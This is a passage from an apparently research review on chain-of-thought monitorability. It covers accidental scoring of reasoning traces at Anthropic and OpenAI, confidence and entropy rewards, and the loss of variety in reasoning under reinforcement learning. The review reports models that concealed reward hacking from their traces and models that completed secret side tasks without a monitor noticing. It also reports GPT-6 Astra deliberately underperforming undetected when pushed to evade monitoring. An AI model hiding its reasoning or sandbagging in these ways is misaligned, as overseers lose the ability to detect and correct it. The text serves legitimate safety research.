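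Indirect pressure on the reasoning trace, from rewards on answers, may already matter more than direct pressure. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guesses that Claude models write down much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. He suspects that Claude doesn't separate its trace sharply from its answer and sometimes reasons in the answer, so training on answers carries over to traces. He thinks this mostly makes a model less likely to write out reasoning it doesn't need to write out, and does little to help it do hard reasoning without writing it down. If these guesses are right, a rule against scoring traces protects less than it seems to.

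### Accidental scoring at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI had both said that they wanted to keep traces out of the reward. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 clarifying that it still did not train on the model's chain of thought. Guan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that OpenAI considers the ability to monitor traces an important part of its safety strategy. During 2026, both companies disclosed that they had scored some traces by mistake.

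Anthropic's April update reported a technical error that gave reward code access to the reasoning traces in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. In some cases the code included preference models. The error was confined to tasks using a computer's graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research counts at least one earlier incident, in which a separate error exposed the traces in under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training.

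Anthropic published further estimates in its August 2026 risk report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The table lists them next to the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking.

| Model | Estimated share of training episodes with a scored trace |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |
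| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% |

The August figures count only exposed episodes that Anthropic trained on, which may be why the Mythos Preview figure is lower than April's 8%. Mowshowitz treats the August figures as lower bounds. Anthropic says it found more leaks after believing that almost all of them were fixed.

In April, Anthropic didn't know whether the error had changed how Mythos Preview reasons. In one mildly reassuring test, the model solved mathematics problems just as well when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so the useful content was in the ordinary meaning of the words and not in a private code. But a paraphrase test can't detect what a trace leaves out. By August, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believed that the exposure had made Mythos Preview's traces substantially harder to monitor. The evidence came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which the model tries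 to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic saw no sign that the traces had become less faithful, so this may be another case in which monitorability declined but faithfulness did not.

OpenAI, by contrast, concluded that its own accidental trace scoring did little harm. It had built a system to detect trace scoring automatically, ran it on past training, and found that some of its graders (language models that score other models' work) had been able to read the traces. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) assesses OpenAI's evidence. OpenAI found that seeing the trace had no measurable effect on the graders' scores, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. It also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the monitorability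 score unaffected, but it didn't repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research calls this moderately strong evidence against a serious loss of monitorability. It rules out a large effect, but both checks could have missed a small one. To see whether the traces had influenced the scores, OpenAI compared graders that could read them with graders that couldn't. The two kinds agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't read the traces and had slightly different prompts. If the prompt differences alone cause disagreement in 3% of cases, as Redwood thinks plausible, the comparison could easily miss an extra 1% caused by the traces.

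Redwood gives an example of a harm that both checks would miss. Suppose 0.1% of the affected traces mention a goal of gaining power, and the grader lowers the score only for those. With 1.5% of all episodes affected, the grader would lower the score in 15 episodes per million (the review prints a figure ten times higher). The model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal, while its monitorability score, which depends on quite different behaviour, stayed the same.

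Even fifteen in a million can matter because the training runs are so large. Redwood estimates that this run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If access to traces changed 1% of the scores in the affected episodes, 1.5 billion tokens of training would have put pressure on the traces. That could exceed the total training in nearly all the published research on how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability. OpenAI keeps the actual size of the run secret for commercial reasons.

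Redwood's reviewer says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the news had caused, and puts the chance that the training suppressed mentions of power-seeking or similarly worrying goals at perhaps 3%. If it did, the trace would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, but it would no longer provide an early sign that the model had such goals. The reviewer also says that the case depends on trusting OpenAI and would not convince a reader who assumed that the company had selected its evidence.

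The two companies' findings are compatible. Mythos Preview's share of scored traces was over three times GPT-5.4 Thinking's, and its exposure was concentrated in a few kinds of task. But neither company varied the amount of exposure on these models while holding everything else fixed, and Greenblatt's guess is another possible explanation for uninformative traces at Anthropic. The accidents are therefore better evidence for being cautious about scoring traces than for any particular limit on how much to score.

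### Which confidence rewards score the trace

Rewards for self-certainty, low entropy or the log-probability of the whole response are direct pressure in Korbak and colleagues' sense, because nearly all the tokens they score belong to the trace. Likelihood rewards are harder to classify. Redwood suggests checking for accidental leaks by changing the trace in a finished episode, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the reward changes. A majority vote or an ordinary correctness check would pass this test. A self-certainty reward would fail it, and so would a likelihood reward, which depends on the probability of the reference answer after that particular trace.

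The argument depends on which features of the trace can affect the reward. With a likelihood reward, the only such feature is how probable the trace makes the reference answer. Without a logarithm, this reward equals the correctness reward on average, so it puts the same average pressure on the trace as a reward that researchers already regard as fairly safe. Taking the logarithm changes the size of the pressure, but two traces that make the answer equally probable still get equal rewards.

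An entropy reward can give different scores to two traces that lead to the right answer equally often. Suppose both do so 80% of the time, and both contain 900 tokens of working with an average entropy of 0.2 nats. One also has a 100-token passage that weighs up two approaches, with an average entropy of 1.0 nats, which raises its overall average to 0.28. If GRPO compares only these two responses, the one without the passage gets an advantage of +1 and the one with it gets −1. A likelihood reward would give both an advantage of zero. The entropy reward therefore changes what the model writes down without changing how often it is right, a risk that leaving traces unscored would avoid.

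A method can't be classed by its formula alone. RLSF measures confidence only on the answer, so it affects the trace as a likelihood reward does. CoVo is a form of majority voting but also scores the intermediate steps, which makes it partly direct. *NOVER* combines a likelihood reward, which works through the answer, with a direct reward for short traces. Even ordinary correctness training often includes a KL penalty, which compares the trace token by token with what the original model would have written. This penalty also puts direct pressure on the trace, but it favours the wording of a model that learned from human text, so it should do more to keep the trace readable than to disguise it.

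Confidence rewards also apply far more pressure than OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning traces did. In INTUITOR, self-certainty is the whole reward in every episode, whereas OpenAI's graders received the traces in 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes, and the traces may not have affected the scores. In separate experiments, OpenAI trained models with various amounts of deliberate pressure on their traces and checked whether the traces changed, including in how confident they were. Redwood finds the results compelling evidence that the accidental training was too small to cause substantial changes of that kind. But the results are little reassurance about INTUITOR, which scores every token of every trace.

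Confident wording is different from low entropy. A model may assign a very high probability to "I'm not sure" as its next words. A reward for low entropy would then score those words well, although a grader looking for a confident tone might mark them down.

### Pressure without a forbidden topic

Baker and colleagues' experiment is an imperfect analogy because its penalty depended on what the trace disclosed, so a model could earn more by cheating without mentioning it. A confidence reward doesn't depend on the topic, so a sentence about cheating lowers the reward only if it is harder to predict than what the model would otherwise have written. A stock phrase such as "Let's hack" could be quite predictable. The reward therefore creates no specific incentive for concealment. Redwood's scenario about power-seeking also requires a grader that lowers the score because of what a remark means,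 which an entropy formula can't do. Some researchers class rewards on traces as aligned with the reward for the output, orthogonal to it or in conflict with it. They would find no obvious conflict here.

A length penalty is a closer comparison. Korbak and colleagues mention it as an extra training objective that might cause a model to skip important reasoning steps, even though it doesn't target any particular content. Confidence rewards have similarly made responses far shorter in programming. A model under such pressure can most easily drop remarks it doesn't need to solve the problem. These may include some of what a monitor looks for, such as a comment that the tests are easy to fool. The steps the model needs are less likely to be dropped, at least while accuracy holds up.

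Rare remarks could nearly disappear even if the traces stayed the same length. Suppose a model writes one of two traces, and the one with a revealing remark has a probability of 0.001. If the reward is the response's log-probability under the original model and the KL penalty's coefficient β is 1, the best policy squares both probabilities and rescales them. The trace with the remark then appears about once in a million responses instead of once in a thousand. The same would happen to any equally rare remark, whether or not it was revealing. Rewards based on entropy or self-certainty needn't have this effect, since they don't directly reward choosing the likelier token.

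## The case that confident reasoning can stay readable

Scoring a model's written reasoning doesn't always make it less useful to a monitor. For example, a reward for reasoning in capital letters puts direct pressure on the trace, but a model could earn the reward while still writing out its plan to cheat. The optimistic case for confidence rewards is that a preference for predictable wording may be just as harmless.

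### When scoring the trace does harm

In 2026, a group of safety researchers proposed a way to predict the effect of a trace reward before training begins. They split the total reward into an output reward, which depends only on the model's answer or action and so shapes the computation behind it, and a trace reward, which depends only on the text of the reasoning and so shapes the words. The researchers assume that a model starts out describing its reasoning fairly openly, and ask whether it can keep doing so under both rewards.

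The trace reward and the output reward are in conflict if no text that earns a high trace reward could describe the computation that earns a high output reward. OpenAI created such a conflict by penalizing flagged reasoning while cheating on the tests still earned a reward. The rewards are orthogonal if some text can both earn a high trace reward and describe that computation, as with the capital letters. They are aligned if writing high-scoring text forces the model to do computation that improves its answer, as rewarding valid steps in a proof is meant to do. According to the framework, only a conflict makes traces harder to monitor.

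The researchers tested this on a task in which the model follows a series of coin flips and reports the final state. In one version, they penalized long traces so heavily that the model used abbreviations, and a reader could no longer be sure what it was tracking. In both this task and a second one involving programming, monitorability fell sharply when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they didn't. Conflicting rewards were also harder for models to satisfy, which may explain why some earlier attempts to provoke concealment failed. The framework mainly concerns reasoning that the model must write down to reach its answer.

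A small training run at Google DeepMind fits the prediction about conflicts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the company's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a run in which the reward put direct pressure on the trace. Signs of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how the task is scored) became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in its traces. The share of hacks that the trace didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, which means the traces still mentioned nearly two-thirds of them. In a comparable run without access to the traces, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

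### Confidence rewards under the same test

The researchers didn't test confidence rewards, so applying the framework to those rewards is an inference. In routine work, rewarding confidence seems unlikely to conflict with keeping the reasoning readable. In long addition, once the model has written down a column's digits and the carry, the next digit is almost certain. The working is easy for the model to predict, so a reward for low average entropy gives it little incentive to leave the working out.

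Search is a harder case because a model that solves a number puzzle by trying combinations is uncertain each time it picks one or considers giving up on an attempt. An accurate record of the search therefore scores worse than text that goes straight to an answer.

A model that is uncertain between two diagnoses also has high entropy wherever it has to name one of them. It can raise its reward by settling on one early or by using the same stock phrase in every such case.

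These examples don't quite meet the framework's definition of a conflict. The model could learn to try additions first, then subtractions, and so on in a fixed order, which would make its choices predictable while keeping the whole search in the trace. A confidence reward can favour an orderly search as much as one left out of the trace, and what the model learns depends partly on which appears in its samples. The much shorter responses in the programming experiments suggest that those models mostly dropped text.

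The framework also assumes that an output reward forces the model to do the necessary computation. INTUITOR has no such reward because it rewards only self-certainty. If a model trained with it stops searching, its accuracy may fall without lowering its reward. The model therefore doesn't need to keep searching outside its trace, and the trace could still show its reasoning accurately, even if that reasoning is worse.

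Concealment is more plausible when a trainer combines a confidence reward with a correctness reward, because the model benefits both from searching and from showing little uncertainty. A capable model could do both by searching in its activations, at least on problems short enough to solve that way. On longer problems, it would have to give up some accuracy or confidence.

A confidence reward also depends on the model's own probabilities, so which text scores well can change during training. A reward for capital letters, by contrast, would score the same text the same way throughout. Under a confidence reward, any habit the model picks up becomes easier for it to predict and so earns more, even if the habit is a shorthand that nobody else can read. Without a KL penalty, the reward does nothing specifically to protect readable habits.

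### Monitorability under correctness rewards

Ordinary correctness training provides some evidence that confidence and readability can increase together. Earlier studies found that monitorability often improves early in such training, even though the training doesn't reward it. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) investigated how general this effect is.

They trained Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, two small models that already wrote long traces. They rewarded correct answers, with a small bonus for using the expected format. Some runs used only one kind of problem: mathematics, programming, science or instruction following, where a program checks whether a response obeys the constraints in the prompt. Other runs mixed all four kinds, or all except instruction following. Each of these runs lasted 800 updates, with 16 responses per question.

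They measured monitorability mainly with hint tests in which the hint pointed to a wrong answer. In the multiple-choice versions, the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, a piece of leaked grading code, or an answer obtained through unauthorised access. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, served as the monitor. The table gives the two models' average gains in g-mean squared, which rewards a monitor both for catching responses that used the hint and for clearing responses that didn't use it.

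| Training data | Gain by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, and it depended on the training data. The early figures somewhat overstate the improvement because they compare the starting score with the best score from the first 300 steps. Picking the best of several noisy scores tends to show a gain even when nothing has changed, so the 0.06 gain for science may reflect little real improvement. On Qwen3-4B, science training lowered monitorability slightly on science questions and considerably on programming and a test of deliberate underperformance.

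Training on instruction following also helped when it came last. Xiong and colleagues trained both models for 600 updates on the other three kinds of problem, then for another 600 on instruction following. Qwen3-4B's monitorability peaked at 0.64 and the DeepSeek model's at 0.57, compared with 0.54 and 0.42 for the mixture without instruction following. Part of that advantage may come from the 400 extra updates.

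Models' accuracy correlated positively with their monitorability on some tests and negatively on others. When the DeepSeek model trained only on instruction following, its traces became easier to monitor while its overall accuracy fell substantially.

### Lower entropy and higher monitorability

To look for an explanation, Xiong and colleagues then measured the models' average token entropy on questions without hints at many points in training and compared it with monitorability. In most tests, the versions of a model with lower entropy were easier to monitor. The relationship was especially clear for the DeepSeek model on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, where the correlation was about −0.82. In that test, entropy could statistically account for about two-thirds of the variation in monitorability.

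They suggest that the model may settle on a narrower set of reasoning patterns, which are easier to monitor. That would be good news for confidence rewards, many of which lower entropy directly. But every model in the comparison was trained on correct answers, and entropy and monitorability may both have changed for some other reason during training. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) also warns that average token entropy mixes successful responses with failed ones and reasoning with formatting, and that it varies with length. A model could lower it just by learning tidier formatting.

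The scoring method may also have produced part of the correlation. Xiong and colleagues exclude questions on which the hint seems to have no effect, but they judge this from only a few responses. If a hint has no real effect and the model gives the hinted answer 10% of the time with or without it, then comparing four responses with the hint to four without will make the hint seem to work on about 24% of such questions. A monitor that correctly finds no influence scores zero on those questions.

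If the model becomes more settled and gives that answer only 2% of the time, the hint will seem to work on only about 7% of such questions. The average score could therefore rise as entropy falls, even if the traces are no more informative. Xiong and colleagues exclude whole test sets where the hints have little effect overall, but this doesn't remove individual questions of this kind from the remaining sets.

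Their experiment with problem difficulty gives some further support to the idea that sharpening helps. After they trained the DeepSeek model on mathematics problems that it solved in at most half of 16 attempts, its average monitorability was 0.21. It was 0.39 after training on easier problems and 0.36 after training on a mixture. On the mathematics tests alone, monitorability was 0.06 after training on hard problems and 0.45 after training on easy ones. They suggest that the model solved the hard problems too rarely for training to sharpen its distribution.

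Confidence rewards could test whether sharpening is what makes traces monitorable, because they sharpen a model even on problems it never solves. Monitorability should also rise on those problems if sharpening is the cause, but not if the benefit comes from finding solutions that work.

### Attention to the prompt

A more serious warning comes from the same study's measurements of attention, the weights that determine how much the computation at one token draws on earlier tokens. Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability rose as the trace and the answer attended more to the prompt, but tended to fall when the answer attended more to the trace. One would expect the opposite if answers had come to depend more on the written reasoning.

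The hint is part of the prompt, so a model that attends closely to the prompt is more likely to mention it. The model can then score well on the hint test even if its trace has little influence on its answer. Xiong and colleagues call this danger a "false sense of monitorability". Close attention to the prompt might also explain why instruction-following training helped so much, since that training rewards it. Such a model may be good at reporting a hint that someone else supplied but might not report a plan of its own.

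Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights are only indirect evidence of what causes an answer, so they ran a second test. They changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, the results mostly agreed with the hint test. For the DeepSeek model, they agreed on competition mathematics but were less consistent on general questions. The high scores are therefore unlikely to come entirely from repeating the prompt, at least for Qwen.

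### Longer training and longer traces

In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), OpenAI reported on two of its frontier reinforcement-learning runs, which were much larger. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little, which is close to the pattern in the smaller models. OpenAI cautioned that these were only two runs and that much larger ones could still reduce monitorability. The experiments didn't examine confidence rewards.

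Confidence rewards often change how long a model's reasoning is, and OpenAI has examined how that length relates to monitoring. It trained a family of models whose pretraining computation varied by a factor of about 100, then gave each the same reinforcement learning in mathematics, science and programming. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it may need to write less. At similar accuracy, a smaller model that reasoned at length was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly.

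Choosing the smaller model takes more computation and may sacrifice some accuracy, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The evidence for the trade-off is limited, because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

Xiong and colleagues found that allowing longer responses during training lowered monitorability, so rewards that shorten traces may not always harm monitoring. When they raised the limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, the DeepSeek model's average monitorability score fell from 0.36 to 0.29, although its accuracy improved slightly. On programming questions, the score fell from 0.47 to 0.30. The researchers suspect that the higher limit encouraged rambling or repetitive reasoning.

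The two findings are compatible, because OpenAI changed how long trained models reasoned, whereas Xiong and colleagues changed the length limit during training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) provides further evidence that longer reasoning isn't enough to make models easier to monitor. On its safety tests, rewarding longer traces didn't improve monitorability, while a different training objective improved it and made traces shorter. So a confidence reward might do little harm if it removed only repetition, but a monitor would lose useful evidence if it removed failed attempts and second thoughts.

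### Readable traces in newer models

Recent models show that a reasoning trace can stay readable while becoming less useful for monitoring. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability was lower at most output lengths, so shorter traces can't fully explain the decline. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is also less likely to include incriminating information in its trace. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

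Even if a confidence reward kept reasoning traces in plain English, it could still weaken monitoring in other ways. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, treat readability as one of five conditions for monitoring. The model must also need the trace for complex reasoning, the trace must be faithful, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and reading the trace must add information beyond what the model's actions show. They note that Astra can do many more tasks without a trace than earlier models could. Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though it describes the model's traces as legible and informative.

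Conflicting rewards are hard to satisfy, which gives some protection. How long this difficulty lasts probably depends on how well models can control what they write in their traces. Researchers have recently measured this control by asking a model to solve a problem while obeying a rule about its reasoning, such as avoiding the word "chromosome" in a genetics question. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, Lee, He and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed such rules only 2.7% of the time in its trace, compared with 61.9% in its final answers. Control was weaker in models with more reinforcement learning, which was reassuring.

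Later work at OpenAI was less encouraging. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can both increase models' control over their reasoning traces. They also found that base models that predict text better can solve more problems without a trace. They describe both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect traces to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. A combination of rewards that does little damage now could therefore do more damage in a later model, which might satisfy both rewards more easily.

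### Misleading traces without a trace reward

The framework of aligned and conflicting rewards focuses on problems caused by rewarding the trace. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found that a trace can be misleading even when its text isn't rewarded. They trained three open models on three tasks, each with a reward that contradicted the instructions. One task asked for a response within a word limit but rewarded responses that exceeded it. Another asked the model to score two equally good responses but rewarded a preference for the one written by Gemini. The third asked for working code but rewarded code that passed some tests and failed others.

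By the end of training, the models did what the reward favoured 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for models trained with a reward that matched the instructions. A monitor that read the question and the trace flagged only 18% of these cases. The monitor's average g-mean squared was 0.13, about half what guessing would score. In their traces, the models wrote about the task they had been given and little about the behaviour that training had taught them. In the word-limit task, for example, the traces mostly discussed how to stay within the limit, but the responses could be three times too long.

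Exceeding a word limit requires no written reasoning, so this result falls outside the framework's main concern. The programming task tests that concern more closely, but its results varied greatly between repeated runs. For gpt-oss-20b, the average score and the standard deviation were both 0.27.

Training with confidence rewards creates a similar mismatch between instructions and reward. INTUITOR prompts the model for a correct solution but rewards it for certainty. If a model learns to add predictable text or settle on an answer too soon, its trace may still read like an ordinary attempt at the problem, with no mention of certainty as a goal.

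## Whether confidence rewards reduce the variety of reasoning and the doubt it expresses

A confidence reward makes a model's next word easier to predict. Researchers use "diversity" to mean several different things, and whether the reward also makes the model's reasoning less varied depends on which meaning they use.

### Four meanings of diversity

Diversity can mean the spread of probability over possible next tokens, measured as entropy. It can also mean how much a model's traces differ across repeated attempts at one question, how many different answers those attempts reach, or how much the traces change from one question to another.

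Training can reduce the variety of a model's openings much more than the variety of its answers. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a correctness reward and had it attempt each of 120 competition problems 16 times. Counting the first 300 characters as the opening, the number of distinct openings per problem fell from 15.6 before training to 3.2 afterwards. The number of distinct answers fell from 9.4 to 8.0.

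Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, use a standard identity from information theory to separate two of these meanings:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

Here X is the question and Z is the trace. H(Z) is the entropy of the traces pooled across all questions, and H(Z|X) is the average entropy of the traces for a single question. The mutual information, I(X;Z), measures how much a trace reveals about the question that produced it.

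Suppose there are two equally common questions and four possible traces. The model uses traces 1 and 2 equally often for one question, and traces 3 and 4 equally often for the other. H(Z) is then 1.39 nats, the sum of H(Z|X) and I(X;Z), which are each about 0.69. If training leads the model to use traces 1 and 2 equally often for both questions, H(Z|X) is still 0.69, but I(X;Z) falls to zero. A trainer who watches only the entropy for each question would not notice that the reasoning no longer depends on the question.

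Wang, Gui and colleagues call this template collapse, and it is one of four combinations:

| | Traces depend on the question | Traces ignore the question |
|---|---|---|
| Varied for one question | Diverse reasoning | Template collapse |
| Uniform for one question | Compressed reasoning | Low-entropy collapse |

To estimate mutual information during training, they compute the probability of each trace given each question in the batch, then check whether the question that produced the trace gives it the highest probability. With 64 questions, traces unrelated to their questions would pass this check 1.6% of the time.

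The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B on tasks that included mathematics, navigation over slippery ice, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The link between traces and questions weakened well before the success rate fell, while the entropy of the traces for each question stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best estimate of mutual information had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. The first correlation is modest, and the negative ones suggest that more varied traces went with slightly lower success, if anything.

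They trace template collapse to questions on which all of the model's attempts earn similar rewards. These rewards provide little training signal, so most of the update comes from terms such as the KL penalty, which have the same effect whatever the question. When they trained only on the questions with the most varied rewards, success on Sokoban rose from 12.9% to 28.9%, and the average over four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%.

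All these runs rewarded success at the task, so any lesson for confidence rewards is an inference. A confidence reward favours predictable text on every question, so a stock way of reasoning that is easy to predict could spread from question to question. In an extreme example, the small model in Zhao and colleagues' low-entropy run collapsed into writing one repeated character. The mutual-information check could miss milder cases, because a trace that copies the numbers from the question into a fixed template would be easy to match to its question, even if the template doesn't suit the question.

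### Success over many attempts

Researchers usually measure the effect of lost variety with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k for a large k shows how many problems the model can solve at all.

Suppose a model solves problem A 70% of the time and problem B 5% of the time, and gives the same wrong answer to a problem each time it fails. Sharpening squares the probability of each answer and rescales the results to sum to 1.

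| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sharpening | 70% | 5% | 37.5% | 98.1% |
| After sharpening | 84.5% | 0.28% | 42.4% | 58.1% |

The sharpened model is more accurate on a single attempt, but it has almost lost the ability to solve problem B.

Correctness rewards can have a similar effect. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained on correctness rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

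With that many attempts, a model could reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the traces for the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. They found at least one valid trace for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. They concluded that correctness training makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably without teaching it new ones.

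Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the decline but dispute that conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH training set. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but pass@256 fell because it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

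Their explanation starts from the eight attempts a model typically makes at each problem in a training step. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which puts pass@256 at almost 1. Further training on that problem can't increase the number of problems the model can solve, but it still sharpens the model. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The loss of variety from reinforcement learning therefore depends partly on which problems the trainer uses.

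### Coverage without an answer key

A confidence reward should suppress rare correct answers more than a correctness reward does. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) considers a problem that the model solves in 1% of attempts. A group of eight attempts has no correct answer 92% of the time, so a correctness reward usually produces no update from that problem. Zhou argues that the rare solution disappears because training on other problems sharpens the model before it has found that solution often enough.

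A confidence reward updates the model even when every attempt is wrong, so training on a problem would make its rare correct solution less likely, as would training on other problems. Even when one of the eight attempts is correct, it gets a higher reward only if the model was also unusually confident in it.

Experiments with majority votes fit this reasoning. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), the number of different answers fell steadily under a majority-vote reward but stayed much higher under a reward based on correct answers. The paper's label-free method, which gives partial rewards instead of all-or-nothing votes, kept the number close to that higher level. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), the spread of response lengths shrank to between 400 and 650 tokens in label-free training, compared with 800 to 1,500 in training on true labels. This shrinkage may be an early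 warning, since it came before pass@k fell.

Training a model with known correct answers doesn't fully prevent the loss of variety either. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) measured the entropy of final answers over 256 responses per question, before and after correctness training. Entropy fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions the base model almost never got right. On the harder questions, the trained model often settled on a wrong answer.

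### Early gains and later losses

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of variety and doubt under rewards computed from token probabilities, though it measures accuracy and wording rather than pass@k. The researchers tested self-certainty, low token entropy and average log-probability as rewards. They prove that all three lower the model's average token entropy, although for two of them the proof assumes that training can adjust each probability independently. They then trained five Qwen models on the MATH training set, with eight responses per problem and a small KL penalty.

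The table gives MATH500 accuracy in percent under the self-certainty reward. The last column gives the frequency of certain words that mark a turn in the reasoning, before training and at step 80.

| Model | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 80 | Transition words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 45.4 | 0.007 → 0.003 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 53.2 | 0.054 → 0.034 |
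| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 52.2 | 0.053 → 0.044 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 49.6 | 0.005 → 0.002 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 67.0 | Not reported |

Two of the models improved for about 20 steps and then fell below their starting scores. The model specialized for mathematics kept improving, which the researchers attribute to its stronger knowledge of the subject. The instruction-tuned model got worse from the start.

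The early gain in score came mostly from better formatting. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B answered 291 of the MATH500 problems correctly, but 31 of those answers were in the wrong format. At step 20 it had 289 right answers, all but one in the right format. By step 40 it had only 261 right answers, and its score had fallen too. (The paper prints 235 instead of 261 because it swapped its totals for right and wrong answers.)

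To find out why the instruction-tuned model gained nothing, the researchers averaged its weights with the base model's in various proportions and trained each mixture. Mixtures that started with an average entropy of 0.489 nats or more improved, while those at 0.436 or below showed little or no gain. The researchers conclude that confidence rewards help only models that start out uncertain. But a mixture with more of the instruction-tuned model presumably also starts with better formatting, so it has less to gain from improving its formatting. The lack of gain also doesn't extend to every instruction-tuned model, since Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained four points on MATH500 in earlier work by Zhao and colleagues.

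The later decline also depends on the reward and the test. Under the low-entropy reward, Qwen3-4B rose from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH500 by step 80, but fell from 50.0% to 30.8% on AIME 2025. AIME problems are harder, and the model had up to 20,480 tokens for each response, compared with 3,072 on MATH500. Deliberating less therefore made the model more likely to finish within the limit on MATH500, but helped little on AIME. The AIME drop amounts to only about five problems, but it suggests that the reward removed some reasoning that the model needed.

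### Transition words and expressed doubt

The last column of the table counts occurrences of 14 words: but, however, wait, suppose, assume, if, let, check, unless, perhaps, maybe, might, alternatively and recall. The researchers chose these words because they tend to have high entropy and mark a change of direction in the reasoning. After "wait" or "alternatively", a model may question its last step or try another method. A confidence reward discourages these changes of direction because the model is uncertain when it makes them.

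*No Free Lunch* attributes the rise and fall in accuracy to the loss of these words. In its account, an untrained model is underconfident and expresses doubt about answers that are already right. Some training corrects this, but further training makes the model accept its first idea.

One of its examples asks for the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1. The untrained Qwen3-1.7B found the right answer, −13x + 3, and confirmed it by substituting x = 1 and x = −1. It then kept going over whether the terms should be in another order until it ran out of space. After 40 training steps with the low-entropy reward, it gave the right answer and stopped. After 80 steps, it chose a valid method but added up 5x + 7x − 12x − 8x − 5x as −5x, and answered −5x + 3 without checking. Substituting x = 1 would have exposed the mistake, because the polynomial equals −10 there and −5x + 3 equals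 −2.

The word counts only partly support this account. For Qwen3-4B, the frequency of the listed words had dropped by step 20 and then stayed about the same, while accuracy kept falling. The list is also a rough measure of doubt, since "let", "if" and "suppose" are common in mathematics.

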